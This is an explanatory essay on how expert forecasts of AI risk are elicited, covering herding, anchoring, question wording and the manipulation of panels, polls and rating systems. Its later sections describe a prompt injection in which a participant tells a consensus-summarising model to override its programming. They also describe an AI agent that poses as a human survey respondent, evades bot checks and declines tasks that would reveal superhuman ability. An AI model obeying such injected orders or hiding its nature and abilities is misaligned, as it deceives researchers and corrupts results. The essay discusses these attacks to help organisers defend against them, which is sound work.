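Showing experts more of each other's numbers may not do much to help them learn from each other's evidence. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, found that accuracy improved by comparable amounts whether groups saw every estimate or only the average. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes a Delphi-like experiment with factual and logical questions in which people saw only a summary of others' answers, and this still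 influenced them substantially.

Talking lets people exchange reasons. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, asked 5,180 people at a live event to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They first answered eight questions alone, with 20 seconds for each. Then, in groups of five, they had a minute to agree on an answer to each of four of the questions. Finally, they answered all eight alone again.

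The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 individual first answers. A second try cannot explain much of this, because collective error on the questions people had not discussed fell by less than 3%. The group answers also don't look like averages. Navajas and colleagues tested seven simple rules for combining answers, including following the most confident person and giving less weight to outliers, and the real group answers were more accurate than any of them. In a follow-up with 100 people, participants rated "we shared arguments and reasoned together" 7.7 out of 10 as a description of what they had done, and rated "we averaged our estimates" 5 or less on every question.

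This is good evidence that brief discussion can help people learn, at least about facts they partly know. Someone who remembers how many floors a building has can help the group estimate its height. In alignment, people often know the arguments already and disagree about how much weight to give them, so discussion may teach them less.

*Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát, 2020) provides evidence that discussion also makes influence less equal, even when everyone has the same number of contacts. Some people talk more or are more persuasive. Exchanging written, anonymous reasons may reduce this problem while keeping much of the benefit of discussion, which is an argument for full Delphi over a version that feeds back only statistics.

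For individuals, the risk from any of these exchanges seems small. In Pilgrim and Becker's reanalysis of numeric exchanges, online chats and face-to-face discussions, people were more likely to improve or stay the same than to get worse, even in groups whose average became less accurate. The most accurate quarter of participants also tended to benefit.

### Groups that become more extreme

In Navajas's experiment, discussion brought members of the same group closer together but moved the groups further apart. Psychologists have found a related effect, called group polarisation, in which a group often takes a more extreme position after talking than its members held on average beforehand. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that like-minded groups are especially prone to this because their members mostly hear new arguments for the side they already favour.

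Advocates of deliberative polling reply that their random samples are not like-minded and that their briefings give both sides' arguments. The AI glasses poll partly supports this reply. Opinion stayed divided on glasses that ask before recording, but the majority against glasses that decide for themselves grew by 18 points. Participants who began with no opinion could account for about half of that rise. The rest could be due to polarisation or to good arguments against such glasses.

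Experts can be right to move to an extreme, as the two who went from 80% to 94% show, but this depends on whether their arguments were independent. If ten safety researchers each mention the same paper, a listener who counts it as ten pieces of evidence will become far too confident.

Dividing experts at random among several small panels that run in parallel would help show whether they are learning or conforming. If all the panels move in the same direction, the experts may be responding to the same good argument. If the panels end up far apart, the outcome depends on who spoke first or what happened to come up. Parallel panels can also make the combined answer more accurate. Navajas and colleagues found that combining revised answers from different groups, one from each, gave 26% less error on average than combining the same number of answers from fewer groups.

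### Who gives way in a panel of language models

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested similar questions with panels of AI judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers to questions about little-known technologies, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. People or less capable language models then judged which copy was right. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic, and the researchers had to induce this belief in the models.

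The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after reading a debate. When groups of people combined their judgments by weighted voting, their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. No method of combining judges significantly improved the accuracy of the language models, even with larger panels.

In panels of similar models, correct minorities gave up their answers more often than incorrect minorities corrected theirs, even when the correct minorities had been more confident before the discussion. In panels of different models, the pattern reversed. The result for similar models looks like herding toward errors, though the models' starting beliefs were simulated and the judges were weaker than the best models of late 2026. It also suggests that replacing a panel of experts with many copies of one model is risky, since the copies will tend to share mistakes.

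### How many independent experts a panel contains

Human experts share mistakes as well. Suppose each expert's error has variance *v*, and the errors of any two experts have correlation *r*. The variance of the average error of *n* experts is then

*v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*.

With *k* fully independent experts it would be *v*/*k*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the panel is worth:

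*k* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

The table compares a panel of 10 with one of 272, the number of experts surveyed for the 2026 Delphi on AI risk.

| Correlation between errors | 10 experts are worth | 272 experts are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 272 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 73 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.7 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |

If the correlation between experts' errors were 0.1, even an unlimited number of experts would be equivalent to only ten independent ones. Recruiting people whose errors have a different source helps far more than adding similar experts. For example, if errors had a correlation of 0.3 within a large group of safety researchers and within a large group of economists, but none between the groups, each group would be equivalent to 3.3 independent experts and the two together to 6.7.

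The correlation between alignment experts' errors is unknown and cannot be estimated from the spread of their answers to a single question, because an error that everyone shares shifts all the answers equally. Ordinary confidence intervals are calculated from that spread, so they leave out shared error. The interval for dangerous capabilities in the 2026 Delphi implied a standard error of about 2.4 points. If the experts' errors had a correlation of 0.1, the standard error relative to the truth would be three to four times as large. Estimating the correlation would require many questions with known answers, to see how often the same experts were wrong in the same direction.

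There are good reasons to expect it to be above zero. Safety researchers tend to read the same books, reports and forums. Most of the safety researchers in Field's survey came from one fellowship programme. Open Philanthropy supported both Carlsmith's report and the 22-person adversarial collaboration. Employees of AI companies share a commercial interest and see similar internal evidence. Sceptics share influences too, since most of those in the collaboration were superforecasters with similar habits of reasoning.

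The shared views may still be right. People who study the same strong evidence ought to give similar answers, and the formula concerns only their errors. But anonymity doesn't make those errors independent, because hiding who gave an answer doesn't change where it came from. Feedback can make matters worse. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* points out that when most of a crowd is wrong in the same direction, seeing each other's answers concentrates the estimates around the wrong value, which can look like agreement.

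### Opponents who did not converge

The strongest evidence against widespread herding among AI risk forecasters is how little opponents have changed each other's forecasts. Neither the 2022 tournament nor the 22-person project brought the two sides close together. If simply seeing another person's forecast strongly influenced these participants, the gap should have narrowed much more.

Confidence may be part of the explanation. Lorenz and colleagues found that influence did less harm on easier questions and among people who were more confident in their answers. Someone who has thought about AI risk for years is less likely to be swayed by a histogram than a student who is guessing the length of the Swiss border.

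However, experts who resist their opponents may still conform to their allies. A sceptic who ignores a concerned researcher's estimate of 25% might still hesitate to go above 1% if every other forecaster she respects is below it. Both groups in the 22-person project gave great weight to their own peers' opinions, perhaps out of loyalty or perhaps because they believed those peers had better judgement.

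An experiment could help separate these explanations. Organisers could give every sceptic the same written argument for a higher estimate, telling a random half that it came from a fellow sceptic and the other half that it came from a concerned researcher. They could choose an argument that people on both sides had endorsed, so that neither label would be false. If the sceptics raised their estimates more when told that the argument came from their own side, the label would be influencing them as well as the argument. Some of that influence could be reasonable, since an argument that persuades someone inclined to reject it is probably better than one that persuades someone who already agreed.

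## How wording and starting numbers shift expert answers

A questionnaire can influence experts even if they never see one another's answers. Anchoring occurs when a number or option shown beforehand pulls an expert's answer toward it. Unlike herding, anchoring doesn't require other people, so keeping experts apart does not prevent it. Framing is a related problem, in which two wordings of what seems to be the same question produce different answers.

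In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people watch a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65. The participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Dividing the difference between the estimates by the difference between the anchors (10 and 65) gives a measure of the effect, here 20/55, or 36%. It would be 0% if everyone ignored the wheel and 100% if everyone repeated its number.

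Expertise gives only limited protection against the influence of starting numbers. In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale asked estate agents and business students to value a house, and varied the asking price in the information pack. The difference between the agents' average valuations was 41% of the difference between the asking prices, compared with 48% for the students. An asking price may be real evidence of a house's value, but irrelevant numbers can also influence experts. In a 2006 study by Birte Englich and colleagues, German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before sentencing an imaginary shoplifter. Those who rolled the higher total gave sentences of about eight months, and the others about five.

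### Forecasts decades apart

The best evidence on AI questions comes from surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers surveyed in late 2023. Some estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated the arrival of "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey asked both groups to consider what would be feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

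The forecasts for tasks and occupations were decades apart in all three surveys, starting with the one in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). An occupation seems to consist of tasks, so the date for occupations should not be much later than the date for tasks. The table shows the year by which the combined forecast gave each a 50% chance.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
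|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues do not know why experts gave later dates when asked about occupations than when asked about tasks. The questions also differed in other ways. Only the version about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the version about occupations, people considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job likely to be among the last that machines could do. Thinking of a hard case first may have led them to give a later date for all occupations. They may also have thought of physical work only when the question mentioned occupations.

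Changing only the form of the answer allows a cleaner comparison. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. For high-level machine intelligence, the first format put the 50% point 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. A consistent person who says 17 years in the first format has to give a probability above 50% for year 20 in the second. The formats were assigned at random, so a difference in opinion between the two groups is unlikely to explain the gap. The fixed dates may have been anchors, with "50 years" making a distant arrival seem reasonable, but nobody has tested this.

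Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. The choice matters less for trends, since even the longer 2023 figure, 34 years, was shorter than the 37 years from both formats combined in 2022. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly distinguishes the shift toward earlier dates, which appears under several definitions, from the dates themselves, which depend heavily on the question.

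Comparisons between groups can also hold when the question format changes. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), AI researchers and members of the public predicted both groups' views. Some gave a probability for a fixed date, and others gave a date for a fixed probability. In both formats, each group on average expected the other to think AI would have subjective experience sooner.

### A narrower event with a higher probability

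Grace and colleagues also tried three wordings of a question about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Each respondent saw only one.

| Cause and period in the question | People | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

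The second row should not be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause the disaster. The gap of 3.2 points between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance. Naming a cause may make the event easier to imagine. This makes concern about misalignment harder to measure, since a question that mentions loss of control may get a higher answer than one covering every cause.

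Wording does not always matter. Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and gave some respondents an extra example of such research, on bias in AI models. The difference in answers was well within the range expected by chance.

### From 5% to one in 15 million

The largest known effect comes from a test that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its 2022 tournament. In a survey of 912 American college graduates, the median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, and the median for extinction caused by AI was 2%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample filled in the *X* in "1 in *X*" after seeing ten example probabilities, ranging from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) through death by lightning (1 in 300,000) to a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The medians were 1 in 15 million for extinction, which is 750,000 times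 lower than before, and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which is 600,000 times lower.

The test changed the answer format and added examples at the same time, so it can't show which mattered. Format may play a part. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally see "5%" as less risky than "1 in 20", so someone with only a vague feeling of risk might choose a lower probability when answering in the "1 in *X*" format. Percentages also make tiny probabilities awkward to write, and a person who means "extremely unlikely" may just put 1%. But the examples could easily have had the larger effect, because several were of very rare events. Showing some people percentages with rare examples and others "1 in *X*" with common ones, such as rolling a five, would help separate the two effects.

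It is also unclear how far the result applies to experts. Grace and colleagues suggest that expertise and training with numbers might reduce the effect. In their survey, people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates, which they take as a sign that further examples would not radically lower these people's answers. That seems plausible for someone who has defended the same number for years. But a much smaller effect would still matter. If the format lowered experts' answers by a factor of 1,000, the tournament's median expert estimate for AI-caused extinction would fall from 3% to 0.003%.

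### How a share of votes became a probability

LEAP asked experts to predict what percentage of its panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best match for the AI progress made. In November 2025, the first report on LEAP said that the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, but LEAP had not asked the experts how likely rapid progress was.

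Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. She expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it does not. Her average forecast of the vote share is

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%.

This is her best answer if the scoring rule penalises squared errors, as LEAP's did. If it penalised absolute errors, her best answer would be 10%, the vote share she thinks most likely. Neither number is her 20% probability, and a reader can't infer an expert's probability from the answer. An expert who says 50% may think rapid progress is as likely as not and expect a unanimous panel either way, or he may be certain that the panel will split evenly.

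Critics raised this on an online forum. The institute agreed and within weeks changed the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". It still defended the question, arguing that no official statistic will settle whether progress was rapid, so a vote gives researchers something to score forecasts against. Asking about the vote also separates a stubborn forecaster's own opinion from what he expects his peers to say.

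Correcting the description did not fix the answers, because at least one respondent said he had answered as if the question asked for the probability of the scenario. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, and nobody knows how many others misread it in the same way. This affected one of 18 questions, and the institute reasonably said that its main findings had other support. Still, the 23% is not a usable estimate of the chance of rapid progress. One critic suggested asking experts for their own probability first, and separately for their forecast of the panel's vote. A later LEAP question on AGI is clearer, because the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panellists would agree that AGI exists. The answer to that question is a probability, although it is still about the panel's opinion.

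The scenarios may also have anchored respondents' answers. Even in the slow one, AI completed about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots loaded dishwashers in some homes. One critic thought this far too ambitious for the lowest option, while some panellists thought AI had already reached it. The institute pointed out that choosing the slow scenario as the "best match" also covers anything slower. But respondents can see from the label "slow" what the designers consider slow, and those unsure of their own view may drift toward the middle option.

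### Choices in the 272-expert questionnaire

The questionnaire for the 2026 Delphi on AI risk contains several possible anchors. To save time, Saeri and colleagues filled in each expert's earlier answers at the start of the second and third rounds. Experts could keep an answer by leaving it alone, but had to redistribute points to change it. This probably made answers more stable, so a disagreement that lasted three rounds could reflect conviction or just the effort of editing. Experts also saw histograms of each other's answers, which may have pulled them toward the middle. The design cannot measure either effect because every expert received both the filled-in answers and the histograms.

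The severity scale is another possible anchor. The first draft set the threshold for a catastrophic financial loss at $10 billion. After six experts tested the questionnaire while thinking aloud, Saeri and colleagues raised it to $100 billion, partly because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. They left the top of the "severe" level at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion belongs to neither level. Experts who expect such a loss have to round it up or down, and their answers do not show which they chose. The researchers decided that a sixth level would add too much work for too little precision.

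Each level also equates very different harms. "Substantial" harm starts at one death or a loss of $1 million, and "catastrophic" harm at about a million deaths or $100 billion. A death is thus equivalent to $1 million at the first level and $100,000 at the second. The catastrophic level also includes a total surveillance state and permanent authoritarian rule, which Saeri and colleagues acknowledge might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. They also note that experts may have focused on one kind of harm and neglected others, so a risk could get a high rating because it meets the easiest threshold. Some of the differences between the risks' ratings may reflect how easily experts could picture a financial loss.

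The number of levels could matter too. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found in 2005 that people, even decision analysts, lean toward equal shares when they divide probability among categories. An equal division among five levels gives catastrophe 20%, close to the panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. This may be a coincidence, and the experts did not divide their points equally for every risk. A simple test would be to give half the experts only two levels, "catastrophic" and "not catastrophic". Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across the 10% line, so the finding that 18 of the 24 risks reached it is less certain than it looks.

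The researchers left the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario vague to avoid anchoring the experts' answers, so experts may have imagined different policies. The pilot testers took the phrase to mean realistic near-term measures, which is some evidence that the experts did too, but there were only six testers. Every expert also rated both scenarios. They may have kept their second rating close to their first, or lowered it because the word "mitigations" implies less severe risks. Estimated severity fell for all 24 risks in the mitigations scenario, but real optimism about policy would produce the same pattern. Showing each expert only one scenario would remove both influences but halve the number of answers for each scenario.

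### Anchors in the other methods

Estimates in an argument map depend on how the event at the top is defined. Carlsmith's chain requires over $1 trillion of damage, and that figure may affect what people imagine as a failure. The method of collecting estimates can also matter. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes building a probability network with cancer specialists, who marked all their estimates for one variable on a single line labelled only at 0, 0.5 and 1. The specialists seemed to space their marks to look attractive. Asking them to imagine 100 patients instead worked poorly, because the cancer was so rare that they struggled to picture that many with the right characteristics. An alignment expert would find it even harder to picture 100 worlds with superhuman AI.

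Wording and starting numbers can shift answers even when nobody is trying to slant the result. In Polis, participants infer from the organisers' seed statements what the conversation is about and what a typical statement looks like. If most of the seeds concern extinction, people may never think to add one about surveillance. In a deliberative poll, any estimate quoted in the briefing papers can anchor participants' answers. A control group would show the event's overall effect, but not how much of it came from that estimate. In an adversarial collaboration, participants' own earlier forecasts can be the anchors. The organisers of the 2023 project chose most of the sceptics because of such forecasts, and people may be reluctant to move far from a number they have already given.

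### What organisers can do

Private first estimates are the usual protection against herding, but they do not prevent the effects of wording or starting numbers, because every expert reads the same form. They are still useful if experts write them down before seeing any scenario, example or published figure.

Asking experts for the lowest and highest plausible values before their best guess, as in the IDEA protocol, keeps the best guess from becoming an anchor for the range. The evidence for such procedures mostly concerns overconfidence. In studies by Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010), epidemiologists and ecologists gave limits, a best guess and then their confidence in the range. After adjustment to 80% confidence, the ranges contained the truth about 68% of the time, which was better than in earlier studies. These results do not show that the procedure keeps experts from anchoring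 on a number printed in the question.

Randomised wording has the strongest evidence behind it, since it revealed the effects in the AI Impacts surveys. It measures these effects but doesn't remove them, and it needs many respondents. Suppose 120 experts rate a risk, half with each wording, and the standard deviation of their ratings is 24 points, as it may have been for dangerous capabilities. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is then about 4.4 points, so the researchers could easily miss an effect smaller than nine points.

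A small panel can instead show every expert each probability in several formats. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* recommends this for presenting risks to the public, and it could also work for collecting estimates. An expert who writes 2% would see "1 in 50" beside it and could change either. A forum discussion titled *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts* suggests pointing out what people's answers imply. Experts who put existential risk from biology at 1% and from natural pandemics at 0.8% would see that they attribute 80% of the biological risk to natural pandemics, and could revise their answers. Both ideas are sensible, but nobody seems to have tested whether they make forecasts of AI catastrophe more accurate, and the outcome of a single catastrophe question could hardly show whether they do.

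### Two versions of the test-case claim

Suppose organisers ask 60 alignment researchers about the strong version of the test-case claim. A random half estimate the probability that the AI would hide plans to gain power, and their answers average 30%. The other half estimate the probability that it would not, and their answers average 55%, which implies a 45% probability that it would. With a standard deviation of 30 points in each half, chance alone would produce a gap of 15 points or more only about one time in twenty.

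The organisers could report both figures and then show each researcher the wording they had not seen. If a researcher first gives a 30% chance that an AI has hidden plans and then a 55% chance that it has none, her answers total 85% instead of 100%. She may have been thinking of an AI that hides some of its plans for reasons other than gaining power, in which case the claim needs a clearer definition. If she can't explain the gap, her 30% was less firm than it seemed.

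## How results can be manipulated

Manipulation is deliberate influence on a result by any means other than giving reasons. An organiser who chooses a wording to raise the estimates is manipulating the panel. Careless wording may produce the same answers, but that is unintentional bias. Unintentional bias is easier to deal with because people who discover it in their own work usually want to correct it, whereas a manipulator will look for a way around any check the organisers announce.

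### What organisers control

The people who run a study choose the panel, write the questions and briefing, and decide what participants learn about each other. In the false-feedback experiments, feedback alone moved Delphi panellists toward group ratings that the researchers had made up. A dishonest monitor team could also make up ratings and publish only the later rounds.

*Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), a report for RAND, where the Delphi method began, concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. Sackman wanted to replace it with rigorous questionnaires and controlled experiments, and to keep it at most as an informal exercise. His criticism was broader than manipulation, but it applies here because, without accepted standards for choosing experts and editing feedback, readers can't easily tell a panel stacked toward one view from an ordinary one.

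Defenders of Delphi replied to Sackman in 1975. Peter Goldschmidt agreed that many Delphis had been badly run, but thought this was a reason to criticise those studies, not the method. Joseph Coates thought Sackman had missed the point, because Delphi was meant to gather considered judgment on questions that nobody had the data to settle. Both replies have some merit, but Goldschmidt's leaves readers to check every study themselves, and Coates's makes it hard to say what would count as a failure. A direct test of the organisers' influence would be for two teams to run the same Delphi separately, each recruiting its own experts. If the results differed by much more than chance would explain, the organisers' choices would be the likely reason.

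Participants write most of the statements in Polis, so organisers have less control over the questions, but moderators can reject statements. Gelauff points out that participants are not notified of a rejection and that the exported data do not record when it happened. He counted about 161,000 votes cast on statements before moderators rejected them, and Polis ignores these votes when it forms groups. The rejected statements had drawn 9.3 points less agreement than comparable ones, mostly because more people passed on them. Moderators therefore seem to have removed unclear statements more than divisive ones, though an average over many conversations could hide a biased moderator in one of them.

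### Openings in the 272-expert Delphi

The 2026 Delphi on AI risk could have been manipulated in several ways, though there is no evidence that anybody did so. People could get themselves or their allies onto the panel through two of its four recruitment channels, nominations by colleagues and a public self-nomination form. Between 51 and 109 of the 272 experts must have come through the form or professional networks, depending on whether the 163 known to have come through the other two channels finished one round or all three. Screening questions at the start of the survey enforced the entry requirements, so an applicant might have got in by lying. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried about AI.

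Only nine panellists said they worked at frontier AI companies, so few could correct a mistaken or slanted comment about what happens inside those companies. An interest group can also influence a panel by staying away from it, although nothing suggests that these companies did so.

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, and two of the contributing authors work there. A funder that reviews a study's design could ask for questions that serve its interests. The panel rated finance as one of the most vulnerable sectors, which might help or embarrass a bank. Saeri and colleagues state that the bank did not influence the collection, analysis, interpretation or reporting of the data, and that no author with a competing interest worked on the design or analysis.

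Between rounds, panellists saw an AI-written summary of the panel's comments. The third-round summary on misalignment opened with the predictions of "concerned experts" and mentioned the view that AI has no goals of its own only near the end. A panellist in a hurry might have read only the first half. Someone who wanted to steer the panel could deliberately choose such an order, or tell the model to stress one side. The researchers labelled the summary as AI-generated and let panellists open the full list of 12 comments beneath it. They also reviewed all AI-generated content and published the study's data.

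### Exaggeration and bloc voting

Participants can manipulate a result by giving answers they don't believe. If 20 experts say 5% and two say 99%, the mean is 13.5%, although nobody gave an answer near it. When most answers are low, exaggerating upward can move the mean more than exaggerating downward. An expert whose real estimate is 5% can add 94 points to the total by saying 99%, but subtract only five by saying zero.

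The median in this example stays at 5%. Using the median also removes one motive for exaggerating, because an expert who believes 30% is already above the median and would not move it further by saying 99%. But the size of the two high answers doesn't affect the median even when they are sincere. If both experts work at a company where they have watched a system hide its plans, they may be the best-informed people on the panel, yet the median would be the same if they had said 6%.

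A median also protects less against manipulation when honest answers are spread out. The nine imagined experts gave a median of 10% for the strong version of the test-case claim, that the AI would hide plans to gain power. If two newcomers join and both say 99%, the median doubles to 20%, while the mean rises from 27% to 40%. Publishing every answer would let readers see the two 99% answers. Asking the newcomers for their reasons, as Helmer's procedure does, would help the other panellists judge whether they know something the rest don't.

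If an AI summarises the discussion, a participant can try to give it orders. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes such an attack on a system that writes consensus statements. In its example, five people answer whether Scotland should leave the United Kingdom, and one of them tells the model to override its programming and explain why leaving would be beneficial. Other attacks include a fake finished summary followed by a new instruction. A human reviewer would probably catch anything this crude, but might miss a participant who submits the same argument five times in different words to make it look popular.

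A few early participants in a Polis conversation could keep a statement from getting many votes by passing on it. The formula that chooses which statement to show next gives lower priority to statements that people pass on. If five people have passed on one statement and five have agreed with another, the second gets 1,296 times the priority of the first, other things being equal. This would not have worked between March 2025 and July 2026, when a bug made the selection roughly random.

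### Fake accounts and open votes

Outsiders can join any vote that doesn't check who they are. After a 2019 Democratic presidential debate in the United States, users of 4chan and Reddit posted links to online polls and urged each other to vote for low-polling candidates, according to NBC Boston. They could vote by following the links, without any technical skill.

By default, Polis recognises participants by a browser cookie, so someone who clears it can vote again as a new person. Gelauff excluded two conversations from his analysis over concerns about the integrity of the votes. The Computational Democracy Project's *Gaming Polis*, from the non-profit behind the software, says that people could game it in several ways and that many of these are trivial to detect in the data. It gives no details, to avoid helping attackers. It also argues that a crowd from one camp is not gaming the system,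 because the organisers may know less about that camp than they think. This is reasonable if the aim is to learn what the camp believes, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how large the camp is.

A flood of votes from one side cannot raise the score for agreement across groups very far, but fake accounts can join both sides. In the earlier example, suppose 72 of the 80 people in the larger group accept a statement, but only four of the 20 in the smaller group do. Its consensus score is 0.20. Someone then adds 20 fake accounts that accept this statement but vote like the smaller group on everything else. If Polis puts them in that group, 24 of its 40 members now agree, and the score rises to 0.53. This puts the statement above one that 70% of each real group accepted, which scored 0.47.

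Researchers have tested a similar attack on Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X. X publishes a user's note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful, and it infers their viewpoints from their past ratings. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100 fake accounts that each rated 100 existing notes to appear to hold a chosen viewpoint. The accounts' inferred viewpoints covered most of the range found among real users. In a further analysis of real ratings, up to 10.7% of notes with below-average scores could have crossed the threshold with fewer than ten well-placed extra ratings. The tests covered only the core of the algorithm, without X's other defences, such as its detection of accounts that rate together. X has since added protections against the attack.

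A ranking can be manipulated even when it is based on a large number of honest votes. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compare answers from two anonymous AI models, and their votes determine the models' ranking. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) experimented with about 1.7 million past votes and found that adding a few hundred rigged votes could raise a model's rank (*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*). Any given model appears in only about 1% of contests, but rigged votes in other contests can also help it because the rating system links all the models.

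### Language models as survey respondents

Until recently, fake survey respondents were either crude programs or paid people. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that takes surveys as an invented person with a given age, education and income. It remembers its earlier answers, pauses as if reading and makes typing errors. The agent made ten mistakes in 6,000 trials of questions that researchers use to catch bots and careless people. One item told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the agent always typed 17. It declined 97.7% of tasks that would have revealed superhuman ability, such as reciting the constitution.

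Westwood also calculated that between 10 and 52 of these fake respondents would have changed which candidate was ahead in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 American presidential campaign. The polls averaged about 1,600 people. His agent ran on o4-mini, a much weaker model than those of late 2026.

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing one survey is much easier than remaining in a managed panel, where companies track each member's devices and behaviour over time. They add that nobody can check the agent's results because Westwood withheld its code. One of them works for the survey company Prolific and another has advised it. The distinction between completing a survey and remaining in a panel is still a good one, and Westwood himself notes that an attacker would have to create accounts and get them selected.

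Estimates of how many agents already take part vary widely. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It flagged 11–16% of respondents on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and at most 1% elsewhere, and the flagged answers looked more like the work of older bots than of language models. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), Prolific funded the study and supplied the detector, which had correctly classified 125 surveys completed by AI systems and 124 completed by humans. Westwood objected that outsiders cannot test the detector. Even with a perfect score on so few surveys, it could still miss about 2% of AI responses or wrongly flag about 2% of human ones, and an attacker's agent might be harder to catch than the five in the test.

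*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* gives much higher figures. Between 6% and 41% of participants failed its tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of humans tested in person. If online participants make honest mistakes as often as those tested in person, and the tests catch every agent, the true share of agents is between about 4% and 40%. However, humans who are bored or paste in answers from a chatbot could also fail. The psychologist Leib Litman has found that some suspected bots were people abroad with limited English who wanted the survey fee, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, researchers who had suspected bots in their own data from Prolific accept that their evidence was insufficient.

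A panel of alignment experts is less exposed to manipulation than a public poll, because organisers can invite people by name. Open forms and forum polls are more vulnerable. An AI agent that can maintain an invented personality through a whole survey could probably also claim two years' experience in AI governance. Real experts might also use a chatbot to write their comments, and organisers could then mistake an argument that one model tends to produce for a view that many people had reached independently.

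### Identity, open data and fixed plans

Checking identities prevents people from voting twice, but seems to conflict with the anonymity that lets an employee disagree with her employer. An independent registrar could provide both by checking each expert once and issuing a single-use code, so that the organisers see only the codes. This may not be enough in a small field, because readers could easily identify one of nine people from frontier companies if a published table lists employer type, region and gender. Saeri and colleagues published comments without labels linking those by the same expert, which protects the experts but prevents readers from checking whether a few prolific writers dominated the discussion.

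Open data can help attackers as well as critics. X publishes its Community Notes ratings after 48 hours, and the simulated attack used them to work out the positions of accounts and notes. The same data allowed researchers to find the weakness and fix it. A Delphi study can avoid most of this problem by publishing its data after the last round, when nobody can use it to adjust their answers.

Preregistration, in which organisers publicly commit to a plan beforehand, prevents them from choosing between a mean of 13.5% and a median of 5% once they know which suits them. It doesn't prevent them from choosing a biased panel or using a secret tool. The study that used Prolific's detector was preregistered, but outsiders still cannot test the detector. Independent moderators can guard against bias in how statements are summarised or rejected. For a panel on alignment, an optimist and a pessimist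 could jointly approve every summary and every decision to reject a statement, with a public log of the cases on which they disagreed.

### Rewarding honesty when nobody knows the answer

Forecasters who are paid for accuracy have a reason to be honest, but no one can score a belief about the test-case claim until such an AI exists. In 2004 the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed a way around this called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers a question and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The score for an answer is

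log(actual share who gave it / geometric mean of the predicted shares),

so an answer earns more if it is more common than people predicted. A second score rewards accurate predictions.

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose researchers answer yes or no to whether the strong version of the claim is more likely than not. They all start out thinking it equally likely that 40% or 10% of the field would say yes. A researcher who believes the claim takes her own view as evidence that the belief is common, so she raises the chance of the 40% case to 80% and predicts that 34% will say yes. One who doesn't believe it lowers that chance to 40% and predicts 22%. If everyone else answers honestly, the scores for the two answers (using natural logarithms) are as follows.

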